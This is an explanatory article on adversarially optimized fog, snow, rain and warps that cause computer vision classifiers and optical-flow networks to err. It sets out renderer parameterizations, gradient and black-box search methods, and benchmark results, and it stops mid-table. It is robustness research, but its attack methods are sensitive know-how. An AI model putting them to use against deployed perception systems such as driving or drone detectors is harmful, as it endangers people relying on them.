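# Adversarially optimized fog, snow, rain, blur and warps in computer vision

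## What is an optimized weather perturbation?

An optimized weather perturbation is artificial fog, snow, rain or a similar effect that a program adds to a photograph in the form most likely to make a computer vision model make a mistake. These models are neural networks that take in the pixels of an image and output a label such as "harbour", or a map of where the road is. Bad weather lowers their accuracy, and so do adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose, often very slightly, to produce a wrong output. An optimized weather perturbation is an adversarial alteration that looks like weather. Researchers apply the same method to blur and to smooth warps of the image.

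A parametric perturbation is a change made to an image by a fixed program with adjustable parameters. For example, a program can draw fog on an aerial photograph of a harbour, with parameters that set how dense the fog is, where it thickens and how coarse its patches are. One way to test a model is to choose the parameters at random and check whether the output is still "harbour". The other is to optimize them by trying a fog, measuring how close the model came to an error, and adjusting the parameters repeatedly until the model's label changes.

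In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested both random and optimized fog on eight classifiers of satellite and aerial images, using the same program to make both. The program generates fog from Perlin noise, a computer-graphics method for making smooth random patterns, and mixes it into the photograph at a strength of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With random fog, most of the models kept over 90% of their clear-weather accuracy. After twenty rounds of optimization at the same strength, the fog caused errors on 96.8% of the images that the models had classified correctly in one dataset, and on 99.96% in another.

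This gap is about as large as they get, because the attack's search can adjust the fog at each pixel separately, with only light smoothing afterwards. Given the published step sizes, the twenty rounds can shift a pixel by at most about 10 of 255 brightness levels from its value under unoptimized fog. So most of the damage comes from a faint pattern in the fog rather than from the fog a person sees. An attack that controls only density and wind direction can change the image in far fewer ways.

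### The perturbation set and its budget

Write x for the original image, δ for the list of parameters, and A(x, δ) for the image that the fog program (the renderer) produces from them. An attack also needs a limit, since fog of unlimited density hides everything and proves nothing. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the paper behind a benchmark of unusual attacks called ImageNet-UA, define the perturbation set as every image the attack may produce within that limit:

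$$S_x = \{A(x,\delta) : \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

ε is the budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest entry of δ, ignoring sign, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Budgets for different renderers can't be compared directly. The medium setting in ImageNet-UA is 0.5 (L∞) for fog and 15 (L2) for snow, but that doesn't mean the snow is more severe.

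Most research on adversarial examples instead uses a norm-bounded attack, which has no renderer. It adds δ directly to the pixels, so the budget limits how much each pixel may change. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) shows a typical example, a picture of a black swan in which no colour value changes by more than 32 of 255 levels. A person can still recognize the bird, but a standard network confidently misclassifies it.

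A small parameter change can break such a pixel limit. Suppose the fog program has one parameter, the share of white mixed into the image, and the attack raises it from 0 to 0.3. A black pixel then rises from 0 to about 77 on the 255-level scale. An attack limited to changing each pixel by 8 levels could not produce that image, even though it could pass for a slightly hazy photograph. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) showed the same effect with lighting and object shape. Its rendered changes still looked realistic when the largest pixel change was about 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, while direct pixel changes of that size gave obviously unnatural images.

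The advantage of the pixel attack is that it can change every value in the image independently, within a norm bound, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A fog program with six parameters can move an image much further from the original, but only in the few ways its code permits. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so resistance to one attack does not by definition imply resistance to the other.

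### Searching with gradients

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied for pixel attacks. It relies on the loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. For a weather attack on a model f it goes like this:

1. Pick a random δ within the budget.
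2. Render A(x, δ), run the model on it and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each parameter how much the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly.
4. Move each parameter by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
5. If δ has left the budget, move it back to the nearest allowed point (this is the "projection"). Return to step 2.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

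$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f(A(x,\delta^t)),y))\big)$$

The attack increases the loss, although the method's name keeps the word "descent" from ordinary training, where the loss goes down. With an L∞ budget, the projection clips every parameter to the range from −ε to ε. The ImageNet-UA fog attack takes 80 steps of size 0.05.

Step 3 is the hard part for weather. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of two factors, ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂δ, where I is the rendered image. The first factor describes how the loss changes with the pixels, and standard neural-network software computes it automatically. The second describes how the pixels change with the parameters, and it exists only if the renderer is differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly as the parameters change. Much graphics code is not differentiable. If a parameter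 is a whole number of raindrops, for example, small changes to it have no effect until an entire drop appears at once, so the gradient is either zero or undefined.

Researchers therefore rewrite the weather effects so that they can be optimized. In an earlier version of the ImageNet-UA paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) report that making snow fast and differentiable was "non-trivial" and depended on drawing the snowflakes' intensities from an exponential distribution. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the late 2010s, scored 75.2% on clear images, 74.8% under unoptimized snow and 3.1% under optimized snow.

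### Searching without gradients

When the renderer is not differentiable, or the attacker cannot see inside the model, what remains is black-box search: submit an image, read the output, choose the next image. The simplest version is grid search, which tries every combination of a fixed list of values. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used it for rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. That attack has only three parameters, and their grid had 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 points. They could also compute gradients, which allowed a direct comparison on a standard ImageNet model:

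| Rotation and shift chosen by | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original image) | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 63.4% |
| 200 steps of PGD | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 47.8% |
| Full grid search | 31.4% |

Two hundred gradient steps did barely more harm than a single random draw of the perturbation's parameters. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against these parameters and found many low local maxima where gradient ascent gets stuck. In pixel space, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD from 100,000 random starting points reached local maxima with nearly the same loss.

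The ImageNet-UA attacks, which mostly have many more parameters, behave like the pixel case. There, a randomized search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while a gradient-based search lowered it to 7.2%. The number of parameters probably explains this, since a few hundred tries cover a three-dimensional space fairly well but barely cover a thousand-dimensional one. A better search can lower a reported worst-case accuracy, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

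Grids also grow quickly, since six parameters with ten values each require rendering a million images for every photograph. Evolution strategies instead use the results of earlier tries to choose the next ones. The best known is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws candidate settings from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions (*The CMA Evolution Strategy*, 2016). *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), which uses CMA-ES to search over poses of 3D objects, writes this distribution as N(μ, σ²C), where μ is its centre, σ its overall width and C its shape. Each round draws a batch of settings, renders and scores them, and ranks them. The new centre is a weighted average of the top-ranked settings, and the width and shape adapt so that the next batch spreads along directions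 that have worked. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), the method needs only the ranking, not the scores themselves or any derivatives.

*A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses CMA-ES on a non-differentiable rain renderer. The renderer has six rain parameters (brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur) and a set of artificial light sources. On 300 photographs, the attack reduced the accuracy of OpenCLIP, which labels images by matching them to text descriptions, from 97% to 35%. Testing more candidates per round strengthened the attack up to about 15 candidates, with very little gain after that. The main comparison is with lighting and shadow attacks, so it does not show how much of the 62-point drop comes from the search and how much from the rain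 itself.

### Average case and worst case

Suppose a model classifies 100 images, each under ten fog settings, and exactly one setting per image causes an error. The model gets 900 of the 1,000 foggy images right, so its average-case accuracy, with the fog setting drawn at random, is 90%. Its worst-case accuracy is 0%, because for each image, an attacker who tries all ten settings finds the one that causes an error.

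Average-case accuracy does not determine worst-case accuracy. If ten of the images in the example instead fail under every fog and the other ninety never fail, both accuracies are 90%. Worst-case accuracy also depends on how freely the attacker can choose the fog. In the first version of the example, if the failures are spread evenly over the ten fogs and the attacker must use one fog for all 100 images, only ten images fail. Real fog over a city is closer to this case than to an attacker who picks a separate fog for each image.

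The same distinction separates the ways to train a model. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable weights, and E for an average over the training images and their labels. Ordinary training minimizes the plain loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Random augmentation minimizes the expected loss over randomly drawn parameters:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(f_\theta(A(x,\delta)),y)\big]$$

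Adversarial training minimizes the maximum loss within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(A(x,\delta)),y)\Big]$$

Random augmentation adds one random fog to an image each time the image comes up in training. Adversarial training instead runs an attack against the current model each time and trains on whatever fog the attack finds. In the ten-fog example, suppose the loss is 5 under the bad fog and 0.1 under each of the other nine. With random augmentation, the average loss is 0.59, and nine times in ten the model trains on a fog it already handles. With adversarial training, the model trains on the bad fog every time. This is the method's appeal but also the main worry about it, since the model trains only on fogs that may almost never occur. Adversarial training is also slow, because every training step includes a search.

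Engstrom and colleagues compared random augmentation with adversarial training for rotations and shifts. Because PGD had not worked well, they trained on the worst of ten random draws, which took roughly six times as long as ordinary training. Against the full grid search, random augmentation raised accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9%, while worst-of-ten training raised it to 52.8%. Worst-of-ten training also did better on random test rotations, 73.2% to 68.6%, but this may not be the best that random augmentation can do, because the randomly augmented model had lost ten points on unrotated images and the other model had not.

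### ImageNet-C and the average-case tradition

Most testing of vision models in simulated bad weather is average-case testing. The standard reference is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including snow, frost, fog, four types of blur and elastic warping, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each corruption has five levels of severity. Earlier researchers had tested networks on noisy, blurred and elastically warped images, and ImageNet-C gathered such corruptions into a larger, standardized set. The corruptions don't depend on the model under test. The fog, for example, is a random cloud-like pattern generated separately for each image with the diamond-square algorithm. Hendrycks and Dietterich also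 ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the score measures how a model handles corruptions it hasn't been trained on.

The score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption c, it adds up a model's error rates over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

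The mCE is the average of the 15 results, multiplied by 100. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the harder corruptions from dominating the average. Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in 2019, with 66 on fog, 78 on snow and 85 on elastic warps. The fog score means that ResNet-50 made about two-thirds as many errors on foggy images as AlexNet did.

A good mCE is weak evidence of good worst-case accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues compared mCE with UA2, the average accuracy under eight optimized attacks, for several versions of ResNet-50. Training with DeepAugment, a form of random augmentation, improved the mCE from 76.7 to 61.1 but raised UA2 only from 1.6% to 3.0%. Adversarial training on L2 pixel attacks raised UA2 to 13.9% but worsened the mCE to 89.0.

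## How are fog and haze optimized to cause errors?

Fog attacks use two kinds of renderer. One mixes a random cloudy pattern into the photograph, regardless of what the photograph shows. The other applies a physical formula for how air dims and whitens distant objects, so its fog thickens with distance as real fog does, but it needs an estimate of how far away everything is. The choice of renderer also determines what an attacker can adjust.

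### Diamond-square fog

The random fog in ImageNet-C and the optimized fog in ImageNet-UA both come from the diamond-square algorithm, which Fournier, Fussell and Carpenter published in 1982. It fills a square grid with fog values, working from coarse to fine. Here is one pass on a grid of three by three points, starting from the corners:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2&\cdot&0.4\\ \cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\0.6&\cdot&0.8\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.2&\cdot&0.4\\ \cdot&0.6&\cdot\\0.6&\cdot&0.8\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.3&0.4\\0.57&0.6&0.6\\0.6&0.57&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

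The first step sets the centre to the average of the four corners plus a random offset. In this example, the average is 0.5 and the offset is +0.1, so the centre is 0.6. The second step sets each edge point to the average of its three filled neighbours plus its own offset. At the top edge, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 average to 0.4, and an offset of −0.1 makes it 0.3. To make a finer grid, the algorithm spreads these nine values over five by five points and repeats both steps in each of the four smaller squares, with smaller offsets. The first pass needs five offsets and the second needs 16, for a total of 21.

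A weather simulator draws the offsets at random, whereas the attack optimizes them. Gradient-based optimization works well here because every value in the grid is a weighted sum of the corners and the offsets. Raising the centre's offset by 0.1 raises the centre by 0.1 and each edge point by about 0.03. It also raises the points that later passes add between them. An early offset therefore changes a whole bank of fog, while an offset from the last pass changes only a pixel or its immediate neighbours.

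Since every point except the corners has its own offset, the attack has about as many variables as the image has pixels. It differs from a pixel attack in how much the late offsets can vary. In the published ImageNet-C code, the range of the offsets shrinks after each pass, by a factor of 2 at the lowest severity and 1.4 at the highest. A field 256 pixels wide takes eight passes, so the last offsets have 1/128 of the range of the first ones at the lowest severity and about 1/11 at the highest. An attack that kept to these ranges would have very little control over single pixels at the lowest severity and a good deal at the highest.

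The next step is to mix the field into the photograph. Kaufmann and colleagues give no formula for this in their description of the attack, but the ImageNet-C code that inspired it does the following, where J is the clear image, F the fog field rescaled to run from 0 to 1, m the brightest value in J, and c the strength:

$$I = \frac{m\,(J + cF)}{m + c}$$

The fog strength ranges from 1.5 to 3. If an image's brightest value is 1, the result is 40% photograph and 60% fog at the lowest severity, and 25% photograph and 75% fog at the highest. A dark pixel with a value of 0.2 under a fog value of 0.9 becomes 0.62 at the lowest severity.

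In an earlier version of the benchmark, Kang, Sun and colleagues ran the fog as a targeted attack by picking a random wrong label for each image and optimizing the offsets towards it. For testing, they used 200 steps of about 0.002 each. In their example images, random fog hardly affects the classifier, while optimized fog causes confident errors. The later UA2 score excludes fog because it is not one of the eight main attacks.

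### Fractional Brownian motion

Perlin noise, the other common source of artificial fog, starts from a grid much coarser than the image, with a vector at each node. These are called gradient vectors, but they are unrelated to the gradient of the loss. To find the noise at a point, the program takes the dot product of each of the four surrounding vectors with the displacement from its node to the point. It then averages the four results, using weights that follow the curve 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, where t is the point's position across the cell from 0 to 1, so that no seams appear between cells.

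Suppose a cell has width 1, the arrow at its lower left corner is (1, 0), and the other three arrows are zero. At the point (0.25, 0.5), the dot product is 0.25 and the corner's weight is about 0.45, so the noise is 0.11. If the arrow points up instead, (0, 1), the dot product becomes 0.5 and the noise doubles to 0.22. If it points left, the noise becomes −0.11. An attacker can thicken the fog in one place and thin it in another by turning and stretching the arrows.

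One layer of Perlin noise looks too regular for fog, so programs add several layers, a construction known as fractional Brownian motion (FBM):

$$\mathrm{FBM}(x,y)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} 2^{-k} f(2^k x,\,2^k y)$$

Here f is the basic noise and K is the number of layers. Each layer's details are half the size and half the strength of the previous layer's. The FBM attack in ImageNet-UA optimizes the arrows in all layers. At the medium setting, Kaufmann and colleagues limit the variables to 0.06 (L∞) and take 30 steps of 0.006.

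This gives the attacker less freedom than diamond-square fog does. With a layer of 8 by 8 cells, the attacker controls the 50,176 pixels of a standard ImageNet input through only 81 arrows, or 162 numbers. The noise varies smoothly inside each cell, so the attack can't add detail much finer than the smallest cells.

Because there are few arrows, they also suit a search that doesn't use gradients. Zhuang and colleagues describe a 2025 attack by Ma, Feng and colleagues that adds artificial clouds to satellite images. A small network generates the Perlin arrows. Differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates by recombining them, tunes the network without access to the classifier's internals.

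### FogFool, a fog attack from 2026

FogFool, an attack by Zhuang and colleagues, starts with six layers of Perlin noise, then drops the arrows and adjusts each pixel's fog value directly. After each step, it lightly smooths the fog using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.7 pixels, which barely reaches beyond the neighbouring pixels.

The visible fog probably helps the hidden pattern cause errors, even where the fog causes none by itself. At a fog strength of 0.6, the scene keeps only 40% of its contrast, so the attack's maximum shift of about 10 levels is as large relative to the scene as a shift of 24 levels in the clear photograph.

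Zhuang and colleagues attribute FogFool's strength to broad, smooth structures that filters can't easily remove. Their test with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail but leaves the visible fog in place, only partly supports this. On ResNet-50, compression at quality 50 cut FogFool's success rate from 96.6% to 30.1%, close to the 28.1% that remained for AutoAttack, a standard collection of pixel attacks. Most of FogFool's errors on that model therefore depended on fine detail. FogFool did better against a second filter, which deletes half the pixels and reconstructs a smoother image. It succeeded 68.3% of the time on the network DenseNet-121, against about 23% for the pixel attacks. But the filter itself may have removed much of a scene that the fog had already faded. The researchers would have needed to test unoptimized fog with the same filter to find out.

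FogFool also works on models that the attacker has no access to. Zhuang and colleagues optimized fog against three networks together and then tested the images on five others. On the smaller dataset, the fog fooled those five in 51.6% of cases on average, compared with 50.6% for the best pixel attack. On the larger one, the figures were 83.7% and 76.3%. Unoptimized fog at this strength already lowers the models' accuracy, by up to about a tenth for most of them, which could account for FogFool's whole lead on the smaller dataset. All eight networks are convolutional designs from 2012 to 2019, so the results are weak evidence about newer image models.

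### The atmospheric scattering model

The physical formula treats each pixel as a mixture of light from the object and light from the air in front of it:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

I is the foggy pixel and J is the same pixel in clear air. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. The airlight A is the brightness the fog gains by scattering daylight towards the camera (unrelated to the renderer A(x, δ) of the previous section). The scattering coefficient β describes how dense the fog is, and d is the distance to the object.

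If β = 0.05 per metre and an object is 20 metres away, then βd = 1 and t = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so 37% of the object's light gets through. With an airlight of 0.9, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.63 ≈ 0.64. A brighter pixel of 0.6 at the same distance becomes about 0.79, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.15. At 60 metres only 5% of the contrast remains, which is the threshold meteorologists use to define visibility. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) adds non-adversarial fog of this kind to driving images, with β = 0.03 for light fog, 0.06 for moderate fog and 0.12 for very heavy fog.

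The formula is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how each pixel responds to A and β:

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial A} = 1-t, \qquad \frac{\partial I}{\partial \beta} = d\,t\,(A-J)$$

Airlight affects distant objects more than near ones. Changing the density has the most effect at a distance of 1/β, which is 20 metres in the example. Raising β by 0.01 brightens the dark pixel by about 0.05 at that distance. The same change brightens it by only about 0.01 at 2 metres, because there is little fog between the camera and the object, and by even less at 100 metres, because the fog already hides nearly everything. An attacker who can change only the density of a uniform fog therefore has little effect on the foreground or the far background.

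### AdvHaze

*AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) turned this formula into an attack. It took the distances in each photograph from MiDaS, a neural network that estimates depth from a single image. MiDaS estimates which parts of the scene are nearer or farther, but not their distances in metres, so the values of β in *AdvHaze* don't correspond to any particular visibility.

They built two versions. In the uniform version, the whole image has one airlight and one density, and the attack optimizes just these two numbers. In the uneven version, A and β can vary from place to place, as they might with patchy haze and low sunlight. Without a further constraint this would produce noise, since the attack could set both values separately at every pixel. The uneven version therefore optimizes two raw maps, A′ and β′, and passes each through a Gaussian filter before the formula uses it:

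$$A = A' * f_A, \qquad \beta = \beta' * f_\beta$$

The star stands for convolution, which here replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The smoothness of the haze depends on the width of the filters, which the paper does not give. Gao and colleagues also keep A equal in all three colour channels, so that the haze stays grey.

Both versions start with airlight A = 0.9 and density β = 0.1, and take ten steps of 0.01 using a variant of PGD with momentum. These steps can move the airlight anywhere between 0.8 and 1.0, and the density anywhere between 0 (clear air) and 0.2 (twice the starting density).

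Gao and colleagues tested the attack on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial examples. The targets were four classifiers from 2015 to 2018. These are the results on ImageNet, where "transfer" means that they optimized the haze against the model in the first column and then showed the image to the other three:

| Attacked model | Success, uniform haze | Success, uneven haze | Transfer, uneven haze |
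|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 2.9% | 99.2% | 42–45% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.4% | 99.5% | 43–46% |
| Inception-V3 | 8.2% | 96.4% | 20–27% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.1% | 99.95% | 33–42% |

The uniform haze almost never caused errors. The search method may be part of the reason, because Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient steps do badly when there are only a few parameters. Trying a grid of 400 combinations of A and β would have taken little compute and might have found more errors. But the search alone probably doesn't explain a jump as large as the one from under 10% to over 96%, because an attacker who can change only two numbers has few options.

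The transfer results only partly support the abstract's claim that AdvHaze transfers better than the other attacks. On ImageNet, uneven haze beat all the rival attacks in only three of the twelve pairings of an attacked model with a different test model, and the test model was Inception-V3 each time. On the competition images it beat them in seven of the twelve, with transfer rates from 29% to 61%. Neither result compares attacks of equal size, because the rival noise attacks could change each pixel by no more than 10 of 255 levels, while haze can shift a dark pixel by more than 100.

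Gao and colleagues also compared which images each attack fooled when transferred. The images fooled by haze and by pixel noise overlapped less than those fooled by different noise attacks. They concluded that combining haze with other perturbations might raise the success rate, but left testing this to future work. An attacker could also benefit from the smaller overlap by trying haze and noise separately. If each fools 50 of 100 images and 30 of these are the same, trying one after the other fools 70. This doesn't show whether applying both to the same image would fool more.

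Attacks on dehazing networks have a different target, the restored picture. *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient* (Gui, Cong and colleagues, 2023) adds small pixel perturbations to already hazy images to spoil the dehazed output.

### How much of the link to distance survives

The ImageNet-C mixture, 0.4J + 0.6F, is a special case of the scattering formula in which t is 0.4 everywhere and the airlight varies like the noise field. A car ten metres away therefore loses as much contrast as a building at 500 metres. This error is large for street scenes but small for satellite images, because the ground in them is at nearly the same distance everywhere.

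| Attack | What it optimizes | Number of variables | Does the fog follow distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond-square fog | Offsets | About one per pixel | No |
| FBM | Perlin arrows | Two per grid node in each layer | No |
| FogFool | Fog mask | One per pixel | No |
| AdvHaze, uniform | A and β | Two | Yes |
| AdvHaze, uneven | Smoothed maps of A and β | Two per pixel before smoothing | Partly |

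Fog made with the scattering formula can still be unrelated to distance. If the fog density β can take any value at each pixel, an attacker can produce any transmission t at any distance d by choosing β = −ln(t)/d. For example, a density of 0.05 at 20 metres and 0.025 at 40 metres both give a transmission of 0.37, and an even lower density at a distant hill could make it clearer than a nearby tree. Optimizing t directly, without β or d, has the same effect.

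In the uneven version of AdvHaze, the range of β and the smoothing limit this freedom. At the edge of a car in front of a distant road, the depth map jumps from one pixel to the next but the smoothed density can't, so the haze still changes abruptly there, as it should. Over larger areas, though, the density can vary enough to cancel the effect of distance.

Simulated fog can also be unrelated to depth when no attacker is involved. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) applies a scattering model to drone-detection videos without using depth estimates. Its fog is thickest towards the centre of the image and thinner near the borders, wherever the objects are, an approach the paper describes as a heuristic.

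In the AdvHaze results, the version of the fog that strictly follows distance hardly ever causes errors. But the two versions also differ enormously in their number of variables, so this doesn't prove that realistic fog is harmless. A fairer test would optimize perhaps ten or twenty broad banks of fog, each with its own density, in a scene with measured distances. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhuang and colleagues tried anything in that range.

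## How are snow and rain optimized to cause errors?

Snow and rain appear as many small, separate marks, whereas fog spreads over the whole image. An attack can adjust each flake or streak individually, or only the settings they all share, such as wind direction. In video, each flake must also move plausibly between frames.

### A grid of snowflakes

The snow attack in ImageNet-UA starts from a grid that is almost all zeros. Each non-zero entry is a snowflake, and its value is the flake's brightness. A convolution then spreads each flake into a small mark. For example, if the convolution has weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 along a diagonal, a flake of brightness 0.6 becomes a diagonal streak of three pixels with values 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. If the attack raises the flake's brightness to 0.8, the pixel values become 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4.

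Each streak is proportional to its flake's brightness, so the gradient for a flake is just the weighted sum of the gradients at the pixels it covers. Kaufmann and colleagues optimize only the non-zero entries, so the flakes stay where they were randomly placed and only their brightness changes. At the medium setting, the attack takes 100 steps of size 0.1. The L2 budget of 15 covers all the flakes together, so it would allow a change of 1 in each of 225 flakes, or 0.5 in each of 900.

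In the 2020 version of the benchmark, the attack also optimized the direction of the flakes. Kang, Sun and colleagues noticed that the flakes in their example images grew fainter during the optimization, yet misled the classifier more than the heavy random snow had. A likely reason is that most random flakes land where they make no difference, or even push the classifier towards the correct label, so the attack can dim those and keep the harmful ones. This suggests that the heaviness of snow is a poor guide to how many errors it causes, although the evidence comes from example images rather than a measurement over a dataset.

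On the full benchmark at the medium setting, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the snowy images correctly. Among stronger networks from 2023, ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 4.0%, and DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images, scored 14.2%. The DINOv2 figure may be too high, because a better search might find more harmful snow. Its accuracy under a PGD pixel attack was similar, at 15.3%, but a stronger attack of the same size lowered that to zero. People still labelled 90.0% of such snowy images correctly, compared with 95.4% of clean ones, so the snow did not simply hide the objects.

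Much of the effect is specific to the model under attack. Snow that Kaufmann and colleagues optimized against ResNet-50 lowered that model's accuracy by about 72 points compared with unoptimized snow. The same images lowered the accuracy of a small vision transformer, a newer kind of network, by 23 points and that of a small ConvNeXt-V2 by 16 points.

This renderer treats the photograph as a flat surface, so its flakes do not shrink with distance or disappear behind a tree. That may be a minor flaw in a single photograph, but it is a serious one in video, where each flake's position has to be consistent from one frame to the next.

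### Snowflakes in a three-dimensional scene

*Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) attacks optical flow, the estimation of how far and in which direction each pixel moves between two video frames. Its renderer places particles in the 3D scene, which requires the depth of every pixel and the camera's position in both frames. The animated film Sintel, a standard test for optical flow, comes with both.

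The program scatters a fixed number of particles, usually 3,000, at random through the space the camera can see. It gives each particle a small grey picture of a flake from a library and rotates the picture by a random angle. It then shrinks the picture with distance and blurs it to imitate an out-of-focus lens.

It then calculates where each flake appears in the two frames. Let p be a flake's starting position in three dimensions, m its motion between the frames, and δ₁ and δ₂ the displacements that the attack adds:

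$$q_1 = P(p+\delta_1), \qquad q_2 = P\big(T(p+\delta_1)+m+\delta_2\big)$$

P projects a point in space onto the image, and T accounts for the camera's movement. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a flake that falls 20 centimetres between frames moves 50 pixels down the image if it is 2 metres away, but only 10 pixels if it is 10 metres away. The displacement δ₁ shifts the flake in both frames, while δ₂ shifts it only in the second and so changes its apparent speed.

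Next, the program hides any flake that is behind an object. The obvious rule, visible or not, has no useful gradient, so the renderer uses a smooth version of it:

$$V = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(d-D)}}$$

V is the flake's visibility, d its depth, and D the depth of the scene at that pixel. V is close to 1 for a flake far in front of the scene and close to 0 for one far behind it. The constant β sets how sharp the transition is. The final images use a β of 250, which makes a flake 0.1 depth units behind a wall invisible. Gradients are computed with a β of 30, which gives the same flake a visibility of about 5%, so the gradient reflects that moving the flake forward would reveal it.

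Rain uses the same particles as snow, but with motion blur. The program replaces each drop with 20 fainter copies along 15% of its path, so a drop that moves 50 pixels leaves a streak 7 or 8 pixels long. Because the copies have positions in 3D space, the streaks also bend with the camera's motion.

Finally, the renderer colours the pixels in one of two ways:

$$I_{\text{add}} = I+\sum_j \gamma_j\theta_j B_j, \qquad I_{\text{alpha}} = I\Big(1-\sum_j\theta_j B_j\Big)+\sum_j \gamma_j\theta_j B_j$$

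Here γ is a flake's colour, θ is its opacity and B is its image. Additive blending brightens the background, as a light source would, while alpha blending covers it. If a white flake with θB = 0.4 falls on a grey pixel of value 0.5, additive blending gives 0.9 and alpha blending gives 0.7.

### The loss and its penalty

The attack changes the two displacements, the colour and the opacity of every particle. That makes 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 numbers per particle, or 24,000 for 3,000 flakes. The initial positions, the flake pictures and the basic falling motion stay fixed.

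The goal is to make the network report that nothing in the scene is moving. Write f̌ for the network's estimate on the snowy frames, f^T for the target of zero motion, and N for the number of particles. The attack minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{AEE}(\check f, f^{T}) + \sum_{t=1,2}\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert\delta_t^{\,j}\rVert_2^2}{d_t^{\,j}}$$

The average endpoint error (AEE) is the average distance, in pixels, between the endpoints of matching arrows in two motion estimates. If one estimate has a pixel moving 3 right and 4 down, and the other has it standing still, the error at that pixel is 5.

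The second term penalizes the attack for moving flakes far from their random positions. Schmalfuss and colleagues set α to 1,000. Moving every flake by 0.1 units in one frame, at a depth of 2, adds 1,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 5 to the loss, as much as an average error of 5 pixels over the whole image. At a depth of 10, it adds only 1. Distant flakes can move further because the same displacement covers fewer pixels.

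This is a penalty rather than a hard limit, so the perturbation set has no fixed bound ε. The loss also does not penalise colour or opacity, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Schmalfuss and colleagues judge the result indistinguishable from random snow because the flakes hardly move, but they report no test of this with human observers.

### What optimized snow does to motion estimates

Schmalfuss and colleagues tested six flow networks, dating from 2017 to 2022, by measuring how far each network's estimate moved from its estimate on the clean frames. With 3,000 random grey particles on 115 pairs of frames, the average change was 3.80 pixels for RAFT, 3.77 for GMA and 2.56 for FlowFormer, the three most accurate networks. Optimizing all eight numbers raised these averages to 8.32, 9.50 and 5.71.

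Some of the damage in these figures is correct behaviour. A snowflake moves, so a network that detects its motion should give a different answer at those pixels than it gives on the clean frames. Random and optimized particles both cause this, so it affects the absolute numbers more than the comparison between the two kinds of particle.

Against three of the six networks, optimizing only the colours and opacities was slightly more effective than optimizing everything (5.84 against 5.71 for FlowFormer). That shouldn't happen if the search works well, since the full attack can make all the same changes. The likely cause is the step size, which was 100 times smaller when the attack also moved the particles. The published figures for the full attack therefore probably understate the worst case.

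Tests with white snow on Sintel's whole training set allow a comparison that is less flattering to the optimization:

| Network | 3,000 random flakes | 3,000 optimized flakes | 5,000 random flakes | Strongest pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
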